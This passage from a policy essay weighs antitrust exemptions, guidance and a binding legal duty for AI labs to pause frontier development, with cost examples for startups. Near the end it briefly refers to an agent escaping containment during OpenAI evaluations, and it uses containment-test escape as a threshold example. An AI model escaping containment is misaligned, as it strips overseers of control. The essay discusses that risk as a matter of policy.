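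Ferguson does not oppose all legal clarity. As a commissioner, he dissented when the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines. The White House also promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. The administration appears to welcome cooperation that keeps American labs ahead of Chinese ones and to distrust cooperation that slows them down. S. 5105 would permit both kinds, so the administration could support part of the bill and dislike the rest.

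Hanley and Rao reject the exemption as a ruse. They would instead give the companies' safety talks a proper structure until Washington has what they call "real leadership". Structured talks could deal with much of what Amodei first asked for, because labs can discuss flaws and tests without promising to withhold anything. But the talks would not make a promise to pause lawful. Anyone who accepts this alternative therefore has to either accept that any slowdown will be voluntary or wait for a government willing to require one.

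In a survey published on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be useful. One expert answered "please, no exemption" because they expected Congress to produce an incoherent law. Another noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. At least one would accept either guidance or an exemption for explicit coordination.

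The survey is useful evidence of what specialists think, but the Chamber did not name the experts or count their answers. The survey's second option also combined an exemption with guidance, although these offer very different protection. One expert preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it. That helps if the guidance turns out to be wrong, but a lab planning a two-year agreement would see it as a risk. And if *Professional Engineers* does rule out a safety defence, guidance cannot protect a pause from private lawsuits.

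Neither option mentioned a binding rule, but one expert proposed one, arguing that the major developers had already shown they could not be relied on to prevent these risks and that the government should regulate AI in advance.

### A legal duty to stop

A statute could require any developer to stop work on a model that crosses a set threshold, for instance by escaping a containment test. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because firms that obey the same law are not conspiring. But he also thinks it is the least likely to happen in the near term.

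The advantage of a binding law over an exemption depends on what the maverick would do. Suppose five labs each plan to release an agent that carries an expected loss of $2 billion to outsiders. If four of them pause under an exemption, they remove $8 billion of expected harm. But if half of their work moves to the fifth lab, which does it at twice the risk, that adds back $8 billion and the pause achieves nothing. A law that stops all five removes the whole $10 billion. If only a tenth of the work moved, at no greater risk, the voluntary pause would still remove $7.2 billion, and the case for a law would be much weaker.

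Binding the maverick also prevents any firm from showing, by selling a harmless product, that the threshold was too low. Lawmakers would need to provide another check, such as a developer's right to challenge a threshold with new test results. The threshold should also have an end date, as a private restraint should.

The law would also need inspectors able to find hidden training runs and a penalty large enough to deter a rich lab. It could not directly stop a developer abroad, though it could keep that developer's agents off the American market. A private agreement could try to keep them out only through a boycott.

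Small entrants may suffer most from a badly designed duty. Andreessen Horowitz argues that compliance costs fall hardest on startups, and it favors regulating harmful uses of AI rather than its development. Suppose every developer has to spend $30 million to prove that a new model is below the threshold. A lab that expects to earn $2 billion from its model will pay. A startup that expects to earn $20 million will drop the project, even if its model is nowhere near dangerous. The public then loses a useful product and a firm that might have cut prices, with no gain in safety.

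A cheap first test, with the full examination reserved for models close to the threshold, would prevent most of this damage. If the test cost $200,000, the startup could still earn $19.8 million. Amodei's November outline would similarly apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because the entrant would have to pay for the full examination just as it became a serious competitor to the leading labs. The government could pay at that point, which would also stop the labs from choosing and paying their own examiners.

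Regulating only harmful uses, as Andreessen Horowitz prefers, would spare startups these costs, but it works poorly if an agent can escape during testing, before it goes on sale. The OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face occurred during evaluations. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that the incident prompted Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, to seek new language on containing AI systems in that pending federal bill. A binding containment rule would be narrower than a limit on the pace of progress. It would apply to a maverick without requiring its rivals to agree on anything, and it would burden a startup little if the startup's models could not escape and the test was inexpensive.
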